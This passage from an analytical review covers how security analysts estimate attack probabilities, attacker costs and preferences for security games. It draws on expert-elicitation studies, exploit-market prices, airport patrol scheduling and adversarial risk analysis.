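In the ransomware scenario, the baseline estimates for the five hardest technical stages are 60% for getting in, 50% for running code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading through the network and 80% for encryption. Their product is 11%, in line with the overall figure of about 10%. If all five estimates were 10 percentage points too high, the true product would be under 5%. If all five were 10 points too low, it would be almost 23%. The effect of such errors grows with the number of stages. Ten stages at 0.9 give 0.35 and ten at 0.8 give 0.11, so the total changes by a factor of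 three even though few experts could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other at any single stage.

When an attacker can try several independent routes, with chances p₁ to pₙ, and needs only one to work, the rule is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of success of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability P that at least one succeeds is 0.44. But an insider who tries to smuggle files out on a USB stick may not get a second chance to send them over the network. In that case the attacker should pick the better route, and P is 0.3.

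#### When the stages are related

Analysts often use these rules as though success at one stage were independent of success at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. An expert who considers each stage separately will correctly estimate that the average attacker has a 50% chance of passing it, and multiplying the three estimates gives a 12.5% chance of a breach. But the skilled half passes all three stages 73% of the time and the unskilled half almost never does, so the true probability is 36.5%.

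The product rule gives the right answer if the expert estimates the chance of success at each stage only for attackers who passed the earlier ones. Nine in ten of the attackers who pass the first stage are skilled, so the chance of passing the second stage is 82%, and the chance of passing the third is 89%. Multiplying 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89 gives 36.5%. It is hard to remember at every stage that the remaining attackers are better than average. Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume success only at the stage just before, which works as long as nobody can pass that stage without passing the earlier ones.

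When an attacker has alternative routes, the same error overstates the risk instead of understating it. Shaffer and Voicu consider fifteen flaws in the same piece of web software, each with a 2% chance of being exploited. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is exploited is 26%. If either all of them are exploited or none are, the chance is only 2%, so assuming independence overstates the risk by a factor of 13.

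#### Choosing the stages

Choosing which stages to include also takes judgement. Murray and colleagues include a stage only if failing it would end the attack. They leave out "persistence", which means keeping access after a reboot, because fast attackers can do without it. They also leave out "defence evasion" because the estimates for other stages already account for it. Counting it again, with say an 80% chance of success, would cut the overall probability by a fifth.

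Each stage also needs its own definition of success. An attacker whose first tool fails can try another, and three independent tries at 50% each give an 88% chance that at least one works. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for one probability that covers every use of a tactic during the attack. They also treat each stage as pass or fail, although their reviewer observed that attackers who get about 60% of the files they wanted often have enough for extortion.

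#### Whether splitting helps

Murray and colleagues give reasons for and against splitting an attack into stages. A narrow question is easier to answer and to match with data, and the answers show which stage is holding the attacker back. But a list of stages always omits some ways of succeeding, which an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for without naming them. Experts may also picture different methods at each stage, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when they have data on the outcome of a step but not on how attackers achieve it. Their arguments are sensible, but Murray and colleagues did not test whether the split estimates were more accurate.

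Some older experiments tested splitting an estimate into parts, though not with security questions. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Splitting improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise it often made the estimates worse. A breach probability of around 10% is probably not extreme in their sense, so the result gives little reason to split it into ten parts.

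Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, found that people underestimate the likelihood of causes that a diagram leaves out. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed several branches, the share assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Adding an "other routes" box to an attack diagram is therefore unlikely to make up for routes the analyst forgot.

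A reasonable compromise is to ask experts for the probability of the whole attack as well as of each stage. If an expert says 30% for the whole attack but the stage probabilities multiply to 11%, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the expert can look for the reason before the estimate is used in the game.

### Asking for a range

Analysts ask the expert for a range because a single number doesn't show whether the expert has seen a hundred such attacks or is guessing. They commonly do this in one of two ways.

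With fixed percentiles, the analyst chooses the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. The expert might give a 5th percentile, which the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a 95th percentile, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Shaffer and Voicu ask for just a median and a 90th percentile.

The four-step question lets the expert choose the range first. In the version that Murray and colleagues use, the expert gives:

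1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. a confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the true value

They adopted this format to reduce overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow. The main evidence comes from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 2010). In three studies, 79 specialists in public health and ecology predicted disease rates or the sizes of marine animal populations. With the four-step question, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time. Two of the studies also tested a three-step question, in which the analyst set the confidence level in advance, and this produced more overconfidence. The four-step question is therefore the better choice on present evidence, but much of the overconfidence remains, and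 none of the specialists worked in security.

The expert also has to know which quantity the range describes. Suppose crews succeed at a stage anywhere from 5% to 80% of the time, depending on the company. An expert with good data might still be sure that the average lies between 35% and 40%. Murray and colleagues ask about the average, so they want the narrower range. An expert who gives the wider one will seem far less certain of the average than they are.

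### Turning the answers into a distribution

To use a range in calculations, the analyst needs a probability for every value within it. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the usual choice is a beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β), and when both numbers are above 1 it peaks at (α − 1) / (α + β − 2).

Suppose an expert says that the chance of passing a stage is at least 0.1, at most 0.4 and most likely 0.2, and is 80% confident in the range. A beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 9 peaks at 0.2 and puts 79% of its probability between 0.1 and 0.4, with 9% below and 12% above. The fit is close but not exact, because a beta distribution has only two parameters and can't match every set of four answers. A beta distribution with a peak in the middle would badly misrepresent the belief of an expert who thinks that a sensor catches either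 nearly everyone or nearly no one, because that belief has a peak at each end.

The mean of the fitted distribution is 0.25, higher than the best guess of 0.2, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. Average payoffs depend on the mean, so a modeller who enters the best guess will underestimate the attacker's chance of success. The relative gap grows when the probabilities of several stages are multiplied. For three stages with the same answers, the product is 0.008 using the best guesses and 0.016 using the means, assuming the expert's errors at the three stages are unrelated.

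The fourth answer, the expert's confidence in the range, also affects the mean. If the expert had been only 65% confident in the same range, α = 2 and β = 5 would fit, and the mean would rise to 0.29. Overconfidence therefore makes the result look too precise and, when the range is lopsided, also shifts the number that goes into the payoff table.

Beta distributions are also easy to update, because α and β behave like counts of successes and failures. The expert's original answers carry the same weight as 12 trials in which the attacker succeeded three times. If the company then stages 20 attacks and 10 succeed, α becomes 13, β becomes 19 and the mean rises to 0.41. Shaffer and Voicu use this rule to combine expert opinion about a control with test results, so the opinion matters less as tests accumulate.

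### Words and risk matrices

Many organisations ask experts whether an attack is "unlikely" or "likely" instead of asking for a number. People interpret such words very differently. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

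Safety policies at AI companies also use vague terms. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the levels of hacking ability at which companies say a model becomes dangerous. Microsoft's policy refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers of low to medium skill. The policy of Magic, a smaller developer, includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new flaws, which researchers could try to measure. But it also refers to a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, and readers would probably disagree about what probability that means, as Kent's colleagues did about similar wording.

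A risk matrix is a grid that rates each combination of a likelihood band and a harm band. The bands can hide large differences. Suppose "medium" likelihood starts at 20% and "medium" harm runs from $100,000 to $1 million. An attack with a 21% chance of costing $110,000 is medium on both scales. An attack with a 19% chance of costing $990,000 has low likelihood and medium harm, so it gets a lower rating, although its expected loss is about eight times as large. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that when the likelier events tend to be the less harmful ones, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random.

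Numbering the bands from 1 to 5 doesn't help, because an event rated 4 need not be twice as likely as one rated 2, and multiplying such scores has no clear meaning. Shaffer and Voicu make this criticism of the standard severity scores for software flaws, but then weight their own experts by self-rated expertise on the same kind of scale. They admit that the arithmetic is invalid and call it a practical compromise. Such a compromise is harder to justify in a security game, because its payoffs multiply a probability by an amount of money, and a band number can't stand in for either.

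## How attack costs and attackers' aims are estimated

The amounts of money in a payoff table are harder to estimate than the probabilities. A probability can't exceed 1, so an expert who puts the chance of a breach at 0.5 can be too low by a factor of two at most, but an attack priced at $200,000 might cost ten times as much. The expert also doesn't know what the attacker earns, which tools they already own or how much they fear prison. The nine experts who worked on Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities.

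### Costs with a long upper tail

Analysts often turn three guesses into an average with the PERT formula, which comes from a method that the US Navy developed in the 1950s for scheduling projects:

mean = (low + 4 × best guess + high) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks that an attack would cost at least $50k, most likely $200k and at most $2 million. The mean is $475k, more than twice the best guess. Raising the high value to $4 million increases the mean to $808k, while cutting the low value to zero only reduces it from $475k to $467k. The result depends heavily on the high value, which the expert probably knows least about. The formula also treats that value as an absolute maximum, although attack costs have no upper limit.

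Even a correct mean cost can mislead the defender, because attackers usually know their own costs better than the defender does. Suppose an attack is certain to succeed and would earn the attacker $400k. In a game that uses the mean cost of $475k, nobody attacks. But the beta distribution usually used with the PERT formula gives a 48% chance that the cost is below $400k. Attackers with costs above that amount would not attack, but those with lower costs would. Some of the methods below keep the whole distribution, which is safer.

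### Hours of work

One way to estimate an attack's cost is to ask how long the work takes and multiply by a wage. In *Effort Estimates for Vulnerability Discovery Projects*, Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) asked experts how long a professional tester would need to find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw with no fix yet. They asked about 16 types of project, each with a different combination of four security measures, and combined the answers, giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions. The experts estimated that two weeks were enough for an even chance of finding a severe flaw in every type of project, and that one working week gave a 95% chance in some types. Each of the four measures increased the estimated effort only slightly.

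Two weeks of searching gives an even chance of finding a flaw, but a payoff table needs the average search time. If the chance of finding a flaw is the same every week, the average is 2.9 weeks, and one search in twenty takes more than 8.6 weeks. An analyst who enters two weeks as the average would underestimate the labour by about 30%.

The assumed wage can affect the estimated cost far more. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which cost $80,000 at the $1,000 an hour assumed for the food factory and $8,000 at $100 an hour. The experts in the effort study were not asked what a criminal's time is worth, and it isn't clear who could estimate this.

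A follow-up study, *Effort Estimates on Web Application Vulnerability Discovery* (Holm, Ekstedt and Sommestad, 2013), examined the narrower question of how long a professional tester needs to find an input validation flaw (a failure to check what users type in) in a company's web application, with or without measures such as security training for the developers. This task is well defined, but it is only part of an attack, because the attacker still has to write code that exploits the flaw and then profit from the access. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used data on real zero-day exploits to examine the labour needed to create one, so analysts have more than opinion to consult about writing exploit code.

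Testers may also not represent attackers well. A criminal group that kept an unused flaw from an earlier job doesn't need to search for one, and an amateur might search for months and find nothing. Tools for finding flaws have improved a great deal since 2012, so an analyst should ask testers again before reusing the old estimates.

### Market prices

Some attackers buy their tools, and the prices show what they pay. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) studied a Russian cybercrime market, which he gave the invented name RuMarket. He first joined in 2011, when anyone could register under a false name. After the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, the market expelled its inactive members. Allodi spent more than six months building an identity in related forums before regaining access.

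The market sold exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, in three kinds of package. An exploit kit is a ready-made system that handles the whole attack, from redirecting web traffic to delivering malware. Each age in the table is the time between the flaw becoming public and the exploit first appearing in the market.

| Package | Number | Mean price | Median price | Median age of exploits |
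|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, rented for three weeks | 6 | $694 | $400 | 294 days |
| Malware with an exploit | 6 | $1,735 | $1,250 | 185 days |
| Standalone exploit | 26 | $2,973 | $3,000 | 75 days |

Newer exploits cost more, and the most expensive package cost $8,000. The red team at the food factory put the cost of the wireless attack against defence 1 much higher, at $272k. Much of the difference arises because RuMarket's customers mostly used the same tools on anyone whose software was out of date, while the red team had to get into one particular plant.

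Prices also helped to explain which flaws attackers used. Allodi compared the market with data from the security company Symantec on exploits in widespread use. As a rule of thumb, when the price of an exploit doubled, the odds of widespread use halved. If an exploit costing $1,000 had a 50% chance of widespread use, a similar one would have a 33% chance at $2,000 and a 20% chance at $4,000. When the number of replies to the advertisement doubled, the odds doubled too. This is good evidence that attackers care about cost, although it comes from one market and 38 packages and doesn't show that the price itself caused the difference.

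A price leaves out several things that belong in the attacker's cost:

- the labour of using the tool and turning access into money
- the risk of arrest
- the effort of becoming a trusted customer, which took Allodi half a year

The price of an attack tool also has to be divided by the number of victims. A criminal who rents a kit for $694 and infects 1,000 computers has paid about 69 cents per computer.

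Every exploit that Allodi collected was for a flaw that was already public, so the prices don't cover zero-days or exploits that their owners keep to themselves. The effort study covers flaws that were not yet public. The relevant figure depends on the defender, because an attacker can use a cheap old exploit against a company that hasn't installed its updates but may need a new flaw to get into one that has.

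The price of an exploit is also weak evidence about the attacker's benefit. Someone who pays $3,000 for one presumably expects to make more than that, but the amount could be $4,000 or $400,000.

### How the airport and the air marshals got their payoffs

A terrorist's aims have no market price. The developers of ARMOR, which schedules checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which schedules air marshals, got their payoff estimates from security staff and other experts. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, write that they would ideally have asked the attackers. Since they couldn't, they used experts' estimates based on intelligence.

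For each road into the airport, the experts considered how likely a checkpoint was to stop an attacker, how much damage an attack by that road could do, and the type of attacker. They supplied formulas that calculate payoffs from conditions such as passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and the publicity an attacker would get. ARMOR stores the results for many combinations of conditions, so officers don't have to enter payoffs for each schedule. The formulas are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

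An example from Jain and colleagues shows how much can depend on a guess about the attacker. An attack on a certain target is worth 30 to the attacker if the target is unguarded and −10 if it is guarded, so guarding it 75% of the time makes the attack worth nothing on average. But if the attacker values the publicity even from a failed attack, so that being caught is worth −2 instead of −10, the defender would have to guard the target 94% of the time to get the same result.

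The air marshals had too many targets for staff to judge one by one. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues describe a test with 2,571 flights over one week, each of which needed four payoffs, or 10,284 numbers in all. Rather than ask for each number, they asked for values for attributes that flights share, such as the cities of origin and destination, and combined them with a formula. This reduced the number of entries to 114, regardless of the number of flights. Users could still change the payoffs for a single flight, but Jain and colleagues report that users rarely needed to.

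This is a sensible way to save labour, and staff are probably more careful with 114 numbers than with 10,284. But one bad number affects many flights. If the staff overrate the danger of flights to one country, IRIS will put too many marshals on all of them.

Tsai and colleagues also compared IRIS with simpler ways of scheduling marshals. On the largest set of flights, the defender's payoff was 9% lower than with IRIS if the schedule simply favoured valuable flights, and 19% lower if it treated all flights alike. They scored all the schedules with the payoffs that IRIS had used, so the comparison shows that IRIS does the calculation well, but not whether the staff were right about terrorists.

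### Ranking targets

Experts may find it easier to say which of two targets a terrorist would prefer than to give each a number. In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013), Wang and Bier ask experts only to rank targets. They then calculate how much weight the attacker must give each attribute of a target to rank them that way.

Suppose an attacker cares about deaths and publicity, and three targets score as follows on a scale from 0 to 1.

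| Target | Deaths | Publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 1 | 0 |
| Monument | 0 | 1 |
| Stadium | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If the attacker puts weight w on deaths and 1 − w on publicity, the station is worth w to the attacker, the monument 1 − w and the stadium 0.6 + 0.1w. When an expert ranks the stadium first, the station second and the monument last, the analyst can work out a range for w without asking the expert for a weight. Ranking the station above the monument implies that w is above 0.5, and ranking the stadium above the station implies that it is below 0.67.

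Suppose a second expert ranks the monument first, then the stadium, then the station. That order requires w to be below 0.36. If the analyst started with no view about w, Wang and Bier's approach assigns a probability of one half to each expert's range. If all three targets are equally well protected, the attacker then chooses the stadium or the monument with probability one half each.

Averaging the weights first would be a mistake. The average is about 0.38, which is inconsistent with both experts' rankings. At that weight the stadium is the most attractive target, so the model would give an attack on the stadium a probability of 1, despite the second expert's warning about the monument.

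Some rankings don't fit any value of w, such as one that puts the station first, the monument second and the stadium last. The expert may have made a mistake, or may know of something else that attracts the attacker. Wang and Bier allow for this by adding an unobserved attribute, with an unknown score for each target and its own weight. If that weight is large, the analyst's list of attributes is probably incomplete. Wang (2013), in *Methods Development for Optimal Defense against Adaptive Adversaries*, warns that with only a few targets the unobserved attribute gets some weight even when the known ones explain the ranking perfectly. With 15 or more targets, that weight is small enough to ignore.

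Wang also explains why asking experts to rank targets might be better than asking them for weights directly. In her data on US urban areas, Jersey City has 13,044 people per square mile and New York has 8,159. An expert who says that terrorists care most about population density may not realise that this makes Jersey City a more attractive target than New York, and would be unlikely to rank Jersey City first.

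The city rankings in Wang's thesis are invented, but she also describes a real application in which the experts were graduate students who knew about terrorism and came from countries where support for it was relatively common. They ranked eight kinds of attack. For one student, Wang compared the results with those from asking about preferences more directly. Pneumonic plague, a dirty bomb and a blister agent were the least attractive attacks under both methods, but nerve agents and anthrax came out high from the ranking and much lower from the direct questions. Nobody knows which result was closer to what terrorists think, and a student is not a close substitute for a terrorist. Wang suggests showing the student the discrepancy and asking which answer they trust more.

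Rankings also don't value targets in money, so they can show that an attacker prefers the stadium to the station, but not whether either is worth the cost of an attack. This problem doesn't arise in Wang's basic model, where the attacker always attacks something. To find out whether a defence would deter the attacker, an analyst needs at least one more judgement, such as how much the attacker would pay for a successful attack on the stadium.

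### Modelling the attacker's decision

Adversarial risk analysis combines uncertain costs, benefits and beliefs into a probability for each attack. Standard game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs. In this method the defender admits to not knowing them, and proceeds as follows:

1. List the attacker's options and what could come of each.
2. Give a probability distribution to everything unknown about the attacker, including the cost of an attack, its benefit and the attacker's own estimate of the chance of success.
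3. Draw one value from each distribution and work out which option is best for an attacker with those values.
4. Repeat this many thousands of times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its probability.

The defender does this for each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best average result.

Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues give an example with one attack and one protective measure in *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*. The attacker thinks an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least u. For an attacker who cares only about average profit, u is the cost of the attack divided by its benefit, so an attack that costs $100k and would bring in $300k needs at least a one-in-three chance of success. The defender doesn't know u and describes it with a beta distribution with α = 1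 and β = 2, which has a mean of one third.

The defender also doesn't know what chance of success the attacker expects. It could be anywhere from 50% to 100% without the protective measure, and from 10% to 40% with it. The attacker goes ahead whenever the expected chance is above u. This happens in 92% of draws without the measure and 43% with it, so the measure prevents about half of the attacks and makes the rest less likely to succeed.

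These percentages depend heavily on the distribution for u. If the defender thought that an attack typically cost two thirds of its benefit (α = 2, β = 1), the same calculation would give 58% and 7%. The expert still has to guess, but now about costs and benefits, for which there may be some evidence, such as the prices in RuMarket.

Ríos Insua and colleagues argue that their method is more precise than asking experts for the probability of an attack, but their evidence is weak. They simulated the method 10,000 times, with 10,000 draws each time, and the resulting probabilities had a variance of about 0.00002. For direct answers from experts, they assumed a variance of about 0.056, which is what they would get if the experts knew almost nothing. The smaller variance measures only the random error of the simulation. It is almost exactly what 10,000 draws should produce, and a million draws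 would make it a hundred times smaller without anyone learning more about the attacker. The paper says experiments with people were still to come.

The method has had at least one fairly realistic trial. In *Multithreat multisite protection*, Ríos Insua, Cano and colleagues (2016) used it to help a railway operator choose among eight countermeasures against fare evaders and pickpockets. Transport experts supplied the inputs, a workshop of security specialists reviewed them, and the analysts then tested how sensitive the results were to changes in the inputs. The published figures were altered to protect the operator. Pickpocketing is an easier subject than terrorism because it happens often enough for a railway operator to notice when a model's predictions are wrong.

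### Asking experts whether an attack will come

A simpler method is to ask an expert how likely the attack is. The US Department of Homeland Security did something like this in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment. The assessment used event trees, diagrams that split an attack into successive steps, and took the probabilities of the terrorists' choices from experts. In its review of the assessment, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council objected that terrorists respond to defences, and it repeated the objection in its 2010 review.

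If the warehouse guard has always stood at the front door, an expert can correctly say that the next burglar will almost certainly try the side. But if the owner responds by moving the guard there permanently, burglars will switch to the front and do more damage. The expert's probability applied only while the guard stood at the front, so the owner could not use it to choose a new defence.

An analyst can fix this by asking for a separate probability for each possible defence, which is manageable when there are few defences. For the food factory, with five attacks and five options for the defender, an expert would have to give 20 probabilities (four for each option, since the fifth follows from the others). Covering all 32,768 combinations of mitigations would require 131,072. A model of the attacker's decision can calculate these probabilities from a much shorter list of costs and benefits.

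Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even unbiased, perfectly calibrated experts can mislead the defender, because the attacker may know things the experts don't.

Suppose an expert says that an exploit has a 30% chance of getting through a company's firewall, and that this is the best estimate anyone could make from the outside. The attack costs $400k and success is worth $1 million, so the attacker would lose $100k on average. The defender concludes that no attack will come. But the attacker can buy the same firewall and test the exploit on it first. There is a 30% chance that the exploit works, in which case the attacker goes ahead and makes $600k. If the company loses as much as the attacker's gross gain, its expected loss is $300k.

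This is a strong argument, but it also applies to security games. The defender in the example never asked anyone for the probability of an attack. The mistake was to assume that the attacker knew no more than the expert about whether the exploit would work. An analyst who thinks of this case can handle it in adversarial risk analysis by assigning a 30% chance that the attacker knows the exploit works and a 70% chance that the attacker knows it doesn't. An expert who thought of it could also directly estimate a 30% chance of an attack and say that any attack will succeed.

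In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended using experts' probabilities. They argued that terrorism risk analysis was too new to rely on any single method, and that event trees should be used alongside game models and other approaches.

They have a point, since people can have beliefs about an opponent's choices as well as about the weather. Allodi doubts that probabilities are meaningful for targeted attacks, where attackers adapt their tools to the victim. That is a good reason to distrust frequencies from past attacks, but an expert can still have a degree of belief. Forecasters are often asked about adversaries. In one study that Ríos Insua and colleagues mention, nearly 30% of the questions involved adversaries, including one on whether Syria would use chemical weapons before January 2013. An analyst can check such forecasts once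 the date has passed. However, the forecasters were not also choosing defences against Syria, so the study doesn't answer the Council's objection.

Direct questions therefore seem reasonable when the defences are fixed and the defender is deciding, for example, whether to put extra staff on call next month. They are a poor basis for choosing between defences unless the expert answers separately for each one.

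In practice, game models also include direct judgements about attacks. An expert has to give ARMOR the probability of facing each type of attacker. Jain and colleagues also explain that if the police think an attack on a particular target is likely, they can raise that target's payoff, and ARMOR will send more patrols there. This may well be the right response to a tip-off, but it makes the judgement harder to check. If an officer says that there is a 30% chance of an attack this month, a supervisor can record such statements and see how often they come true, but can't check a payoff raised from 6 to 8 in the same way.

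## How accurate and consistent security experts' estimates are

To check an officer's 30% estimate, a supervisor needs a record of past estimates and their outcomes. A weather forecaster learns the outcome by the next morning, but someone who estimates breach probabilities may wait years for it or never learn it. Direct evidence on security experts' accuracy is therefore thin, and much of what analysts believe about the experts' errors comes from psychology experiments on other subjects.

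### Common errors in judging probabilities

Overconfidence can be severe. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of quantities such as US egg production. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 43% did. Feedback on a first set of questions reduced this to nearly a fifth.

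If an expert gives a narrow range for an estimate in a security game, the analyst may miss that a value just outside it would change the recommended defence. At the food factory, an expert who was sure that both estimates for attack 5 lay between 0.46 and 0.54 would have given the analyst no reason to try 0.55, where the recommended defence changes.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

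An expert who starts from a base rate is anchoring deliberately, which helps if the base rate describes the event being estimated. But if the first page of the briefing gives an EPSS score of 0.04, the expert's estimate of the chance that an attack succeeds may move towards 0.04, even though the score doesn't measure that chance.

People also judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. For *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and the others had the sexes swapped. When 99 people judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. For the same reason, a security expert who has just spent a month cleaning up after ransomware may overestimate how common ransomware is, and underestimate how common an attack is if no victim has publicised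 it.

The fourth error is incoherence. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman report a test of 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, but the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the suspension and invasion together and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

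The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe. Detailed attack scenarios can mislead experts in the same way. "An intruder emails the accounts department, steals a password and encrypts the servers" may seem more likely than "an intruder encrypts the servers", although it describes only one way to do that. The detail is still necessary, but an analyst can reduce the error by also asking for the probability of the broader event and checking that it is at least as high as that of the detailed scenario.

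### Reasons to shade an estimate

Besides making honest errors like those above, an expert may have something to gain from a particular answer. A head of security whose budget grows with the perceived threat has a reason to put the chance of a breach at 40% instead of 20%. Anyone who expects to be blamed for a breach also has a reason to estimate high, because people remember a 5% estimate made before a breach better than a 40% estimate made before a quiet year. The engineer who chose the firewall may instead estimate low.

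This is hard to detect in any single case, because a deliberately inflated estimate looks just like a pessimistic one. The best evidence comes from fields with many recorded outcomes. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine projects out of ten and were 28% higher on average across the whole sample. The estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should have gone in both directions and shrunk with experience, so they concluded that promoters had understated costs to get their projects approved. They inferred this motive from the pattern of errors and did not observe it directly.

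In a security game, an exaggerated estimate may not get the expert what they want. If the food factory's blue team wanted a bigger budget and raised both estimates for attack 5 from 0.5 to 0.6, the model would recommend defence 1, which costs about a quarter as much as defence 4. Few experts could work out in advance which way to distort their estimates. This gives some protection against deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't help a defender who receives a recommendation based on distorted estimates.

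### Fifteen estimates of the same attacks

In Baltic Cyber Shield, an international exercise, six blue teams defended computer networks against a red team of 16. The networks imitated those of critical infrastructure, including the controllers that run industrial machinery. Before the exercise started, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011) surveyed participants for *Expert Assessment on the Probability of Successful Remote Code Execution Attacks*. In remote code execution, an attacker runs instructions on someone else's machine over a network.

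Everyone on the red and blue teams (between 52 and 76 people) received the survey, and 15 completed it. All 15 seem to have been defenders, from five of the six blue teams. They rated their own security expertise at 3.3 out of 5 on average, though one claimed no expertise.

The question asked respondents to imagine attacking a service on a machine in one of the blue teams' networks, to which they could already connect. Three conditions varied:

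- whether the attacker was also an authorised user of the service ("access")
- whether the machine had non-executable memory, which stops it from running code that an attacker has slipped into an area meant for data
- whether the attacker had an exploit for a high-severity or a medium-severity flaw

Respondents gave each of the eight resulting scenarios a probability of success and rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. The standard deviation in the table measures how far a typical answer lay from the average.

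| Access | Protected memory | Flaw | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | High | 85.6% | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Medium | 74.6% | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| Yes | No | High | 81.2% | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| Yes | No | Medium | 65.7% | 14.3 | 3.2 |
| No | Yes | High | 54.7% | 25.4 | 3.1 |
| No | Yes | Medium | 42.9% | 21.7 | 3.1 |
| No | No | High | 52.3% | 30.2 | 3.3 |
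| No | No | Medium | 43.7% | 28.5 | 3.3 |

Respondents agreed fairly well about attackers with access but hardly at all about attackers without it. Their answers for a high-severity flaw with no attacker access and no protected memory averaged 52.3, with a standard deviation of 30.2. This is close to the average of about 50 and standard deviation of about 29 that would result if people picked numbers at random between 0 and 100.

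Confidence barely moved. It averaged 3.3 in that scenario and 3.2 in the fourth, where the answers were half as spread out. A modeller who had one of these experts instead of 15 could not have told from the confidence rating which answers their colleagues would dispute. (This doesn't prove that the respondents were overconfident, since 3 out of 5 has no exact meaning.)

The averages for protected memory are also odd, because in three of the four comparisons respondents gave the attacker a better chance against the protected machine than against the unprotected one. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Holm and colleagues suggest that a skilled attacker can adapt an exploit to bypass this protection when the machine lacks certain other protections, which would explain why it made no difference but not why it would help the attacker.

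Some of the disagreement may come from details missing from the question. Holm and colleagues relied on respondents' knowledge of the exercise network to fill in what the survey left out, such as the other defences in place. When they asked which important factors were missing, they got five suggestions, among them system monitoring and software updates, and no two respondents named the same one. Holm and colleagues took this lack of overlap as a sign that the survey was valid, but it could equally mean that respondents had pictured different attacks. Some respondents also asked to give a probability distribution instead of a single number, which would have shown whether the people who answered 20% and 80% were sure of their answers.

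### Estimates and actual attacks

A wide spread of answers implies that many of them are wrong, but finding out which requires carrying out the attacks. In a follow-up study, *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) compared the 15 experts' estimates with attacks made during the exercise. They concluded that experts generally give "fairly inaccurate advice" about attacks described in such broad terms, although weighting the answers by expertise probably helps.

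The survey described a whole class of attacks broadly, with three yes-or-no conditions, and the same people might have given better estimates for a specific flaw on a specific machine. But modellers of security games usually need broad estimates, because they don't know in advance which flaw an attacker will use.

Expert estimates are rarely checked against recorded outcomes because the data are scarce. Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt (2012) combined expert judgements in *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* because they knew of no quantitative data on how difficult such attacks were. Modellers who use expert estimates because they lack records will usually have no records to test those estimates against.

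Two of the same researchers later ran 1,223 exploit attempts against 204 vulnerable machines on a test network (Holm and Sommestad, 2017, *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*). Eight attempts (0.65%) succeeded, all using the same ready-made exploit.

The lowest average estimate at Baltic Cyber Shield was 42.9%, about 65 times as high. It would be a mistake to conclude that the experts were wrong by a factor of 65, because the two numbers describe different attackers and count attempts differently:

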